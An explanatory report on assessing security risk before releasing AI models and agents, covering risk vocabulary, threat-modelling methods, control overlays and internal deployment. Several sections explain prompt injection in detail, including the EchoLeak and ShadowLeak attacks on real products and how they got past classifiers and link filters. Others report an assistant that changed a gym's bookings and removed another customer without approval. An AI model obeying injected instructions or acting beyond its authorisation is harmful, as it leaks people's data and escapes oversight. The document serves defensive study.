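# Security risk assessment and the release of AI systems with new capabilities

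## How security risk assessment works and what a release decision involves

Security risk assessment means working out how a system could suffer or cause harm, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. It helps people decide whether to put the system into use. Organisations have long done this for ordinary computer systems, and the companies that build advanced AI models now do a version of it too. A release decision follows the assessment and covers whether to make the system available, to whom and with what restrictions. AI complicates this decision because most established methods rely on somebody knowing what the system does, while a model may have abilities that its makers did not plan and its reviewers did not look for.

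### The vocabulary of risk

According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a classic risk assessment has four elements: threats, vulnerabilities, impact, and the likelihood that a threat will exploit a vulnerability. For example, a dental practice might keep 5,000 patient records on a server that its dentists can log in to from home with a password. The records are the asset to be protected. The threat is that a criminal will steal a dentist's password and copy the records. The vulnerability, the weakness that would let the criminal succeed, is that logging in requires only a password.

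Likelihood has two parts in NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012): the chance that somebody tries, and the chance that the attempt leads to harm, both over a stated period. Suppose the practice puts the chance of an attempt in the next year at 50% and the chance that an attempt succeeds at 20%. Severity, which NIST calls impact, is the size of the harm, say $200,000 in legal costs and lost business. A safeguard (ISO's word is "control") is a measure that makes harm less likely or less severe. The practice considers a second login step, a code sent to the dentist's phone, which would cut the chance of success to 2%. The arithmetic is short:

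- Without the safeguard: 0.50 × 0.20 × $200,000 = $20,000 a year
- With the safeguard: 0.50 × 0.02 × $200,000 = $2,000 a year

The first figure is the inherent risk, and the second is the residual risk, which remains once the safeguard is in place. Multiplying is only one way to combine the numbers. NIST prescribes no formula and accepts a risk expressed as either a single value or several separate ones. Separate values are useful because an average cost of $2,000 a year looks small, even though the practice pays nothing in most years and $200,000 in a bad one.

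Marginal risk, a common term in arguments about AI, is the risk that a release adds compared with some baseline. Suppose the practice's old paper files carried an expected loss of $1,500 a year from fire and burglary. The protected server adds $500 a year compared with those files, but it is $18,000 a year safer than a rival practice's server that has no second login step. The server is the same in both comparisons, so a marginal figure is hard to interpret unless the baseline is stated. AI developers have not settled on a baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists comparisons with human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models.

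### The steps of ISO 31000

The dental practice needs an orderly way to get from a vague worry to a decision. *Risk management* (2018), a short guideline from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) better known as ISO 31000, offers one. It applies to any organisation and any kind of risk, so it defines risk broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. Safety engineers usually define risk more narrowly, as the probability and severity of harm to people.

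In the process that ISO (2018) lays out, an organisation sets the scope, context and criteria before it looks for dangers. It decides what it is assessing, describes the surroundings, and sets how much risk, and of what type, it is willing to take. It also decides how to measure likelihood and consequences, and how to account for several risks occurring together or in sequence. The practice might limit the assessment to the server and everybody who logs in to it, and decide to accept no more than $5,000 of expected loss a year from any single cause. It would then apply that scope and limit in the later steps.

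In risk identification, the practice lists the risks within the boundary, such as a stolen password, a fire, a failed disk or an employee who copies files before leaving. ISO advises organisations to include risks whose sources lie outside their control, and to consider the limits of their own knowledge and the biases of the people doing the work. The analysis that follows works from this list, so nobody estimates an unlisted risk or compares it with the limit.

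Risk analysis estimates the likelihood and consequences of each entry, given how well existing safeguards work. For the stolen password, the result is the $20,000 above, ideally with a stated level of confidence. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which is a particular problem when the consequences are severe. It suggests combining several techniques in such cases.

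Risk evaluation then compares the estimate with the criteria. Here the estimate of $20,000 exceeds the criterion of $5,000, so the practice has to act. In other cases the organisation might do nothing further, keep its existing controls, ask for more analysis or reconsider its objectives. The risks that need action go on to the last step.

Risk treatment means choosing a response to a risk and carrying it out. The dental practice could avoid the risk by ending remote login, make the theft less likely or less costly, share the loss with an insurer, or knowingly keep the risk. It adds the phone code, re-estimates the risk at $2,000, and records the risk that remains. But treatment can create new risks. For example, a dentist who loses a phone on a Saturday can no longer look up a patient's allergies. The practice adds this risk to its list. Because treatment can lead to further assessment in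 this way, ISO describes the process as iterative, although people usually draw it as a sequence. Consultation, monitoring and record-keeping continue throughout the process.

For a product, the release decision is based on the evaluation step. In the standard procedure described by Ziosi and colleagues, the maker can release the product if the risk is acceptable, and otherwise reduces the risk and assesses it again.

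### Threat modelling, certification and staged release

Under ISO 31000, organisations choose their own techniques. Three matter most for the release of AI systems, and each depends on assumptions about the system under review.

Teams use threat modelling to find weaknesses in a design while there is time to fix them. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by security practitioners, reduces it to four questions: what the team is working on, what could go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did that well enough. Analysts typically break the system into components and data flows and mark the trust boundaries, where data or requests pass from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. They then work through possible attacks, often with a checklist such as STRIDE. The UK Health Security Agency's *Threat modelling* rules require its teams to do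 this for every new system, after any significant change, new outside connection or security incident, and at least once a year. The method assumes that analysts know the system's parts and what each can do. A login page, for example, may have a flaw, but it will not start performing unrelated tasks. In cybersecurity, threat modelling means finding threats to a system, but in frontier AI, as Ziosi and colleagues note, it sometimes means finding threats the system poses to others.

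Certification gives people who cannot inspect a system themselves a reason to rely on it. An assessor formally states that a defined version of the system meets stated requirements, which in some industries include numerical risk limits. Some standards, such as ISO 31000, offer only guidance and, according to ISO, cannot be used for certification. Certification assumes that the version is fixed, its purpose is known, and its behaviour is stable enough that it will work for users as it did for the assessor. Even for conventional systems, the result holds only for a limited time. NIST describes the validity of any risk assessment as "bounded in time", because missions, threats and surroundings change.

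Staged release lets a developer learn from real use while few people are exposed. The developer makes a system available to one group, watches what happens, and decides whether to widen access. This requires less foresight than certification, but it also assumes that early users resemble later ones closely enough for problems to show up, that the system will behave at the next stage much as it did at the last, and that the developer can withdraw it. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but not once thousands of other people have copies of its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's output.

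### Frontier models, agents and what they can reach

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability available at the time. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets a more precise threshold of 10^26 computing operations used in training, including later modifications (text archived in AGORA, 2025).

A model by itself takes in text or images and produces output. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can take a series of actions, such as reading an email, checking a calendar, booking the appointment and sending the reply. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which proposes a framework for governing such systems, lists four components of an agent: the language model, its instructions, its tools and its memory.

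An affordance is a tool, permission or connection that lets a model act on the world. Examples in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) include internet access, the ability to run code and the ability to prompt other AI systems. A capability is something a model can do under suitable conditions, whether or not anybody intended it. A model's affordances partly determine how close it gets to the limit of its capabilities in a given setting. Whoever grants an affordance can also narrow it, for instance by letting an agent read a calendar but not change it. The terms are not quite settled, and *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* uses "capabilities" only for the actions an agent can carry out with its tools.

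Developers run capability evaluations to find out "what AI systems can and cannot do" (*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, 2025). Evaluators often remove a model's safeguards first, because they can learn little about whether it could fulfil a dangerous request if it refuses. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial on virology protocols in which Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Claude Mythos Preview, without the usual safeguards, and compared its effect with that of an older model, Opus 4.6, and with no AI help.

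The result of such a test depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into getting the model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing power and repeated attempts. Several developers compare results with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have promised to strengthen safeguards or withhold release. Ziosi and colleagues stress that a capability result does not measure risk. Someone who knows that a burglar can pick a certain lock still doesn't know how likely a burglary is or how much harm it would do.

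### Where the release decisions fall

Releasing a model involves a series of decisions by different organisations, rather than a single decision on the day it goes on sale.

| Decision | Who makes it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Start of internal use | Developer | Staff and internal agents begin working with the model |
| Trusted access | Developer | Vetted outsiders gain access, often with fewer restrictions than the public would have |
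| Public release | Developer | Anyone can use the model through a hosted service, or download it |
| Modified version | Developer | Existing users get a model that may behave differently |
| Adoption | Deploying organisation | The model enters a particular workplace, with its data and its users |
| New tool or permission | Deploying organisation, or the developer for its own products | The same model can now do more |

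For a time, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview fit for its own staff and selected partners but not for the public. According to Delaney and colleagues, an early version was available inside the company from February 24, 2026, and Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on April 7. It gave access to a small set of cybersecurity partners but did not plan a general commercial release, on the grounds that the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own and would speed up attacks on major operating systems and browsers.

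The period of internal use and testing before release varies in length. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. For GPT-5, the known figure is the three weeks an outside evaluator had with the model, but OpenAI's own testing may have lasted longer.

Delaney and colleagues argue that using a model internally can be more dangerous than releasing it to the public. Internal models are often the most capable a company has, and some run without the public version's safeguards. These models and the staff who use them can have access to training infrastructure, security controls and the model weights. Few outsiders examine any of this. Delaney and colleagues are concerned with sabotage of the company's research, catastrophic misuse by insiders, and theft of the weights by a person or by the model. They exclude outside hackers because they think an internal model is probably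 no easier to steal than a public one.

In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) described the governance of internal deployment as apparently absent. Some laws have since begun to cover it. California's SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which excludes internal use. But it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to explain how they review their risk assessments before they deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California exempts those reports from its public records law. Delaney and colleagues call New York's RAISE Act substantially identical, and find the European Union's rules less clear about whether they cover internal use.

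Neither state sets a minimum standard for the plan a developer must follow. In spring 2026, there was also no standard way to report on internal models. Both Delaney and colleagues and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) set out to provide one.

The decisions at the bottom of the table get less attention, though many harms appear only after someone has built a model into an application. If the dental practice buys an AI agent to manage bookings, it has to decide which records the agent may read, whether it may send messages without approval, and what to do when the vendor replaces the underlying model. The practice has much less information for these decisions than the developer had. Ziosi and colleagues observe that there is no standard method for listing such dependencies or for dividing responsibility where one company's system connects to another's.

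### Three kinds of novelty

There are at least three ways a system can become able to do something its reviewers did not expect, and a check designed for one can miss another.

A new ability usually comes with a new model, as Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting software flaws did. People can also discover one in an older, unchanged model by finding a better way to prompt it.

An existing model may get a new affordance. For example, a model that is given an email account can contact strangers, even though its weights have not changed since it was evaluated. Conventional security has a close parallel. NIST gives the example of a stand-alone computer, which is less likely to be attacked over a network because it has no network connection. Once the computer is connected, the earlier assessment no longer holds. According to Ziosi and colleagues, AI developers' own safety policies address affordances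 less systematically than capabilities.

Somebody may also combine parts that reviewers approved separately. Suppose the dental practice has one AI component that reads patient records but cannot send anything, and another that sends email but cannot see any records. Both approvals were sound, but once somebody connects the two components, the system can send patient records outside the practice, perhaps because an incoming email contains text that the model treats as an instruction (an attack called prompt injection).

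*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) states the difficulty formally. A diagram can show each capability as a point, with an arrow from u to v whenever having u alone is enough to obtain v. These arrows cannot directly express that u₁ and u₂ together produce v when neither does so alone. A reviewer who checks the diagram one arrow at a time will therefore miss a leak that requires both capabilities. Security analysts knew this informally long before AI agents existed. NIST recommends studying sets of vulnerabilities together, because some become exploitable only after an attacker has used others. Agents complicate the review further because the model chooses which tools to use and in what order, so the designers do not fix the combinations in advance.

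Existing rules on when to reassess a system cover these cases unevenly. The UK Health Security Agency's triggers for review are mostly changes to a system, so a new connection prompts a review, but a newly discovered ability in an unchanged model may wait for the yearly review unless it causes an incident first. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer must publish a report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and the largest developers describe what counts as substantial in their own frameworks. That provision does not require a report when a customer connects an old model to a new tool.

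### Four views of how to govern release

There are four broad views on how to handle this. The first is that AI is software, and that organisations should extend their existing security controls to it. The second is that release should depend on what a model can do. The third is that an assessor should certify AI as safe before release, as happens with aircraft and medicines. The fourth is that developers should release models in stages. A single company may borrow from more than one of these views.

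Disagreements about releasing AI systems are partly about evidence: whether anyone can list new dangers before release, whether test results show what a model can do in use, and whether evaluation can keep pace with new capabilities. They are also about who should decide when a model may be released, since the developer is only one candidate.

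## The view that AI is software and existing security controls should be extended to it

The first of the four views is that AI systems are computer systems, so organisations should manage AI risks within their existing security programmes instead of building a separate discipline. The Australian Signals Directorate and security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand take this position in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, where they describe AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems". CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced the guidance on May 1.

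On this view, deciding whether to release an AI system is much like deciding whether to install new payroll software. The organisation that will use the system asks what it connects to, what it is allowed to do there, and whether the residual risk is tolerable, and gives much less weight to how capable the model is.

### The case for extending what exists

An AI model runs on servers, behind accounts and passwords, and uses software libraries that need updates. An attacker who steals an administrator's password can get at the model or the data it uses, as with any other program. All of this needs protection whether or not the model poses new problems, and security staff already know how to protect it.

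Many AI failures also have ordinary causes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical company that lets an agent handle procurement. For convenience, the company gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's permissions and approves payments. In another hypothetical scenario, an agent that installs software updates is also asked to clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes them because its permissions allow it to. These scenarios don't show how often such failures happen, but the remedy in both is least privilege, the principle that each user or program should have only the access its job requires. Security teams have applied this principle for decades.

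There is also a practical argument for extending existing controls. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* notes that many organisations already use the agency's catalogue of security controls and have procedures for checking that the controls work. NIST expects AI risks to need "methods similar to those required for any type of software". A new discipline would need its own standards, auditors and training, but organisations are already installing agents.

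Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes the same view. Its May 2026 advice on agents was to "apply existing cyber hygiene and governance from the start", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The agency kept its position after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes interim advice of August 20 that again recommends the familiar measures of human oversight, tightly controlled access, and sandboxing (running an agent in an isolated environment). The UK Defence Journal reported that month that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called established security fundamentals "essential".

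None of these agencies thinks existing controls make agents safe for every job. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to assume they may behave unexpectedly.

### An email assistant on a diagram

Suppose the dental practice buys an assistant that reads the manager's email, searches the practice's files and sends replies. An analyst who wants to threat-model it begins by drawing where the data goes:

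1. The manager types a request into a chat window, which passes it to the assistant's software.
2. The software fetches messages from the inbox, to which anybody in the world can write.
3. It searches the file store, including patient records, using the manager's account.
4. It puts the request, its own standing instructions, the emails and the files into one long text, called the prompt, and sends this to the model on the vendor's servers.
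5. The model returns more text. Some of it is an answer for the manager, and some may be a request to use a tool, such as "send this reply".
6. The software carries out the request, and the reply leaves the practice.

The analyst then marks trust boundaries where outside mail enters the inbox, where the software requests a record from the file store, where data passes between the practice and the vendor, and where the model's output turns into an action. The analyst would like to draw another inside the prompt, between the manager's words and the words of strangers, but nothing in the prompt enforces it.

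### The six STRIDE categories

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat, one for each letter of its name. The analyst looks for each kind across a diagram of the system. Microsoft employees published the checklist in 1999, according to *Taxonomy of AISecOps Threat Modeling for Cloud Based Medical Chatbots* (2023).

Spoofing means pretending to be someone else. A stranger might send an email that appears to come from a patient, or a thief might steal the assistant's login credentials and act in its place. Sender verification and short-lived credentials deal with much of this.

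Tampering means changing data without permission. An employee could alter the price list that the assistant consults, but file permissions can prevent this. Someone could also have corrupted the model's training data, and for protection against that the practice has to rely on the vendor.

Repudiation is the ability to deny having done something. If the assistant sends a rude reply from the manager's account, the manager can't prove who wrote it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that when an agent acts under a trusted identity, the logs look legitimate, which delays detection. The practice should therefore give the assistant its own identity and log which request it was handling and which emails it had read.

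Information disclosure is a leak, such as a reply to one patient that includes another patient's records. The practice can reduce the damage by giving the assistant access only to the files it needs.

Denial of service means making a system unavailable. Someone could flood the inbox with long messages, and the assistant would stall or run up a large bill trying to read them. Limiting how many messages it handles per hour would help.

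Elevation of privilege means gaining powers one should not have. A stranger cannot open the practice's files, but the assistant can. If the stranger emails the assistant to ask for a file and the assistant sends it, the stranger has in effect used the manager's access.

So the method catches many problems. An analyst who had never worked with AI could produce most of this list in an afternoon, along with a useful set of tasks for the practice's IT contractor.

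### Where STRIDE strains

In STRIDE-per-element, the common version of the method, analysts ask different questions about different parts of a diagram. They ask whether somebody could impersonate an outside user, or whether that user could deny an action. They check data flows for tampering, leaks and interruption, and running programs for all six threats. The model fits more than one of these categories. To the mail server it is a user, because it logs in and sends messages. To the manager it is a service. To a stranger whose email it reads, it is a data channel, because text that enters through the inbox can influence what the model writes in a reply. An analyst who draws the model only as a program may not check where text from the inbox can end up.

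A single malicious email can also fall under four of the six headings. Its text passes for the manager's instruction (spoofing), alters what the model does (tampering), extracts a file (information disclosure) and uses access the sender lacks (elevation of privilege). Categories overlap in conventional systems too, so this does not ruin the method, but the chosen category affects the remedy. A team that files the email under tampering may add an integrity check, which the email will pass because nobody altered it in transit.

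Adding AI-specific threats to the checklist has still produced useful results. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) builds on a full STRIDE-per-element analysis of a healthcare assistant, supplemented with two catalogues of attacks on AI. The researchers placed the threats at eight security boundaries and grouped them into three families: conventional attacks such as credential theft, attacks on the machine-learning model, and manipulation through conversation. *ThreMoLIA* (2025) predicts that teams using only ordinary software security practice will overlook or mishandle threats specific to language models.

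STRIDE also leads analysts to look for an attacker, and sometimes there isn't one. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period and took another customer off a waiting list. Its user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. Analysts can stretch STRIDE to cover such a case by treating the assistant as a possible attacker. An ordinary check on whether one customer may change another's place would presumably have protected the waiting list. But a team that only asked who might want to attack the assistant would have missed the problem.

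### Why prompt injection differs from SQL injection

The malicious email is an example of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants an instruction in an email, web page or document that the model reads later. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction to the model.

Many security specialists see this as a new version of SQL injection, a flaw they have known about for nearly 30 years. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the NCSC, that the comparison is dangerous. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If the dental practice's website asks for a surname and inserts the answer directly into a database command, a visitor who types SQL instead may get the database to run it and hand over every patient's details.

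Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder and supplies the surname separately. The database then treats the surname as a value rather than as part of the command, whatever characters it contains.

Language models make no such distinction. A model receives one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Developers can put tags around the email, train the model to prioritize the manager's instructions, or filter out suspicious messages. These measures make an attack harder, but the tags, the instructions and the email all still reach the model as tokens in the same sequence. Filters that look for known phrases are especially weak, because an attacker can keep rewording a request. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges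 that someone with lower privileges tricks into using them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully solve the problem for language models.

David C therefore recommends planning for the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use, and setting limits in conventional code outside the model. A discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista produced the rule that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's level. For instance, while the dental practice's assistant handles a patient's email, it could look up that patient's appointments but nobody else's.

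The rule would work, but it has two drawbacks. The practice would need a reliable way to tell that the email came from the patient, since sender addresses are easy to fake. The assistant could also no longer answer a supplier's question by searching the manager's files, which may be what the manager wanted the assistant for. David C concludes that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

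This argument partly supports the AI-as-software view, because the remedy is access control, which security teams understand. It also counts against the view, because a team that expects to eliminate the vulnerability, as it did with SQL injection, will approve systems that it should have restricted or rejected.

Official documents differ on how far existing security controls can be extended to AI. A January 2026 outline from NIST (2026) advises organisations to check incoming data for system commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". The outline covers predictive AI, such as models that forecast when a machine will break down. Many of these models take no written instructions, so the advice may be sound for them. However, one of the outline's two scenarios is about screening job applicants' CVs. David C uses nearly the same case to explain prompt injection, with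 an applicant hiding text in a CV that instructs the recruiter's model to approve it. NIST's comparison with SQL injection would be misleading for a CV screener built on a language model.

### What the safeguards missed in EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot resembles the dental practice's assistant. It reads a user's emails and files to answer questions, though at the time of this case it could not send emails on its own. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could obtain confidential information from Copilot by sending the user a single email. The attack worked if the user later asked Copilot a relevant question, even if they never clicked on anything. The researchers told Microsoft privately, Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May, and both made it public on June 11. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

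*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case from public information and describes it as the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from an AI product in service. Microsoft had foreseen the general threat and had a classifier to catch injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule to limit which servers the chat window could contact. But the classifier missed instructions that read like normal business correspondence, the filter did not recognise every form of link, and the browser rule was too permissive. An attacker needed all three gaps to extract data without the user clicking anything.

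Microsoft's own threat model is not public, so outsiders cannot know which of these gaps its reviewers had considered. But EchoLeak reveals a mistake in the diagram above. The six steps show information reaching strangers only when the assistant sends a reply. The window that displays the assistant's answers can also contact outside servers, so information could still leak that way even if the dental practice took away the assistant's permission to send email.

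Reddy and Gujral matched each step of the attack to controls already in NIST's catalogue, such as input checks, least privilege and restrictions on the flow of information between systems. This is good evidence for the AI-as-software view, though it is easier to match controls to an attack afterwards than to choose them beforehand. A heading like "input validation", for example, covers almost any malicious message. They also analysed, without testing, which defences should stop the final leak. They concluded that strict limits on outside connections and human review would work well, but that labelling untrusted text inside the prompt would not be enough.

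Assessors also disagreed on how serious the flaw was. Microsoft gave it 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), even though both described an attack that required no privileges and no action by the user. The same paper covers ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. The researchers who found ShadowLeak reported that it worked in all of their repeated tests. It sent the data out from the provider's servers, so the dental practice could keep perfect logs of its own network and still miss such a theft.

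### What ATLAS, OWASP and MAESTRO add

STRIDE lists the kinds of threat to look for but gives no examples from AI. Catalogues from two non-profits supply them. MITRE, a US research organisation, maintains ATLAS, which lists the techniques attackers use against AI systems, grouped by the attacker's goal. OWASP, known for its lists of common flaws in web applications, publishes a top ten for applications built on language models, and prompt injection is first on the 2025 list. OWASP also has a list for agents, dated 2026.

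An analyst using ATLAS to assess the email assistant would consider the stages of an attack, including how an attacker would find out that the practice uses an assistant and what they would do after the first success. OWASP's lists also cover mistakes by the builder. Under one entry, "excessive agency", the analyst would ask why the assistant can send email when it could leave drafts for the manager to approve.

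Neither catalogue explains how to carry out an assessment, so teams usually combine them with another method. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a systematic review, applies STRIDE to language-model systems, adds the matching OWASP categories and scores each threat for severity. The scores depend on the setting. For example, an attack that wastes a model's tokens scores higher where it requires no privileges than where it requires high privileges.

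MAESTRO, which Ken Huang published in 2025 through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, is a full method for agents. It divides a system into seven layers: the foundation model, data operations, the agent framework, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents and users. Analysts look for threats in each layer and then for threats that cross layers. In the dental practice, a malicious email would enter through the data layer, the agent framework would carry out its instruction, and poor logs in the observability layer would hide the result. Looking across layers is probably the most useful part, because EchoLeak depended on gaps in several places.

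The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list concentrate on language models and may not fully cover attacks specific to agents. They also call traditional component-level analysis "insufficient" for agents, because risks often come from how components interact. They recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that starts with the losses an organisation wants to prevent and examines how its controls could fail to prevent them. This is a large concession from agencies that regard AI as ordinary IT, although the method is older than today's language models.

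### NIST's control overlays

The most detailed attempt to extend existing controls to AI is a NIST project based on Special Publication 800-53, the agency's catalogue of security and privacy controls. A companion document, SP 800-53B, groups the controls into baselines for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. An overlay adapts a baseline to a particular kind of system by adding controls, changing their wording, filling in values that the catalogue leaves open, or explaining what a control means there.

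NIST builds its AI overlays in three steps. It maps known attacks on AI to controls in the catalogue, identifies which of those controls an organisation with the moderate baseline should already have, and tailors the selection to a use case. The January outline from NIST includes some examples:

- Least privilege (AC-6) is already in the moderate baseline. The overlay keeps the requirement and explains that it applies to AI agents and other non-human identities as well as to people.
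- Vulnerability scanning (RA-5) lets each organisation decide how often to scan. The overlay recommends scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk.
- Threat modelling by developers (SA-11(2)) is not in the moderate baseline, so the overlay adds it. Until then, an organisation can meet the baseline in full without anyone having threat-modelled its AI system.

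The outline also warns that minor configuration changes can significantly alter a model's behaviour. This is even more of a problem for certificates tied to a fixed version.

There are five use cases, which NIST plans to cover in four volumes after an introductory one:

| Use case | Planned volume | Published by October 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | A | Concept paper, annotated outline |
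| Adapting and using generative AI | B | Concept paper |
| Security controls for AI developers | C | Concept paper |
| Single agents | D | Concept paper |
| Multiple agents working together | D | Concept paper |

The work is behind schedule. NIST hoped to publish a first draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January, it was aiming to publish the draft in the third fiscal quarter, April to June 2026, and to finish the whole series in 2027. In October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page still listed only the August 2025 concept paper and the January outline. The dental practice's assistant belongs in volume D, the last volume planned, even though ExecutiveGov reports that the concept paper's example of an agent is an office copilot.

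A companion project, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is also unfinished. A preliminary draft came out in December 2025, and NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". Organisations can apply the underlying controls in the meantime, but one of the main arguments for reusing them is that it saves time, and the AI-specific versions have been slow to arrive.

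The "SI" in the new titles stands for "Super Intelligence". On October 20, 2026, NIST renamed its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) as Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), because an executive order of September 29 directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The overlays still cover the same five use cases, and "predictive SI" still includes software that sorts CVs, so the new name does not reflect a new kind of system. Documents published earlier keep their old names.

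### How much evidence there is that the methods work

There is little direct evidence that threat modelling makes AI systems safer. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) report one small test in *STRIDE-AI*, which gives each of STRIDE's six categories a meaning specific to AI. For example, tampering becomes the poisoning of data or models, and elevation of privilege becomes getting a model to ignore its safety training. *Graph of Effort* (2025) describes an earlier extension of STRIDE that was also called STRIDE-AI.

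They tried the method on one chatbot, built on the small open-weight model Llama-3-8b, which answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. The chatbot ran in a sandbox without real user data. They assembled 50 hostile prompts, ten in each of five categories, and ran each three times because a model's answers vary, for a total of 150 interactions. An attack counted as successful if the chatbot went outside its assigned task, revealed its hidden instructions or produced prohibited content. Two reviewers judged the responses.

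The analysis identified the customers' emails as a critical weak point. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz then stripped formatting code from retrieved documents and put tags around the retrieved text to separate it from instructions. The attacks' overall success rate fell from 80% to 15%. For attacks hidden in retrieved documents, it fell from 75% to 10%, while role-play attacks and instructions split into fragments still worked 20% of the time.

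The improvement is large, but it is weak evidence for STRIDE-AI itself. Both fixes are generic, and a developer could have found them without the method. The study had no comparison group that used ordinary STRIDE or worked without a threat model. Prompt injection was also a well-known danger by 2026, so it was not hard to predict. The study covers a single small model, a limitation acknowledged in the paper, and describes no attackers who adapted to the new defences. The percentages also appear to be rounded, since 15% of the 30 trials in a category would be 4.5 trials.

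Even taken at face value, a 15% success rate is high when an attacker can keep trying. If each email had an independent 15% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed would be 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%. This is why it is so important to limit what a successful attack can do.

There appears to be no controlled comparison of threat-modelling methods on AI systems. A good one might give several teams the same email assistant with the same hidden flaws, assign each team a different method, and count the flaws they find. The nearest study, *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026), instead tested how well eight language models, in 52 configurations, could classify threats to 5G networks under STRIDE. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not well enough for reliable threat modelling. For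 now, organisations choosing between STRIDE and MAESTRO are relying on expert judgement.

### What permissions can and cannot contain

Supporters of the AI-as-software view have a good argument that reviewers may not need to predict a model's unexpected abilities. Suppose the dental practice's assistant can only read one mailbox and write drafts, and a person must approve every message. A new version of the model might turn out to be very good at chemistry or forging letters, but it still could not open a patient's file. The reviewer only has to work out the worst that anybody could do with those permissions. The same reasoning applies to components that are harmless separately but dangerous together, provided the reviewer considers the combined permissions of the whole system.

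This works as long as the limits hold, but the limits are also software. A sandbox that contained an earlier model might not contain one as good at exploiting software flaws as Claude Mythos Preview. The reviewer would still have to know something about the model's abilities, at least to decide how strong the sandbox should be.

Some harms also need no special permissions. A model can explain to a customer how to make a dangerous pathogen while the login is valid, the service runs normally and no data leaks. An analyst using STRIDE would find nothing wrong, because STRIDE covers violations of a system's security, and here the harm comes from the answer. Least privilege does not help much either, since the model only needs to be able to reply.

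The view is therefore strongest for an organisation like the dental practice, which knows its own files, staff and connections. A developer that releases a model to the public has no such diagram. Its customers will connect the model to thousands of systems, most of which the developer will never see. Some customers will want only the text it produces.

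## The view that release should depend on what a model can do

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the drafters of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI start with the model rather than the systems around it. They think a developer should work out which abilities could do the most damage, test for them, and release the model only with safeguards that match the results.

### Why start with dangerous abilities

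Product safety normally starts with intended use. The maker of a dental drill, for example, can describe who will use it, what it will cut and how somebody might misuse it. This isn't possible for a frontier model, because people may use the same weights to book appointments or write malware. Ziosi and colleagues point out that reviewers also have to consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse. But methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

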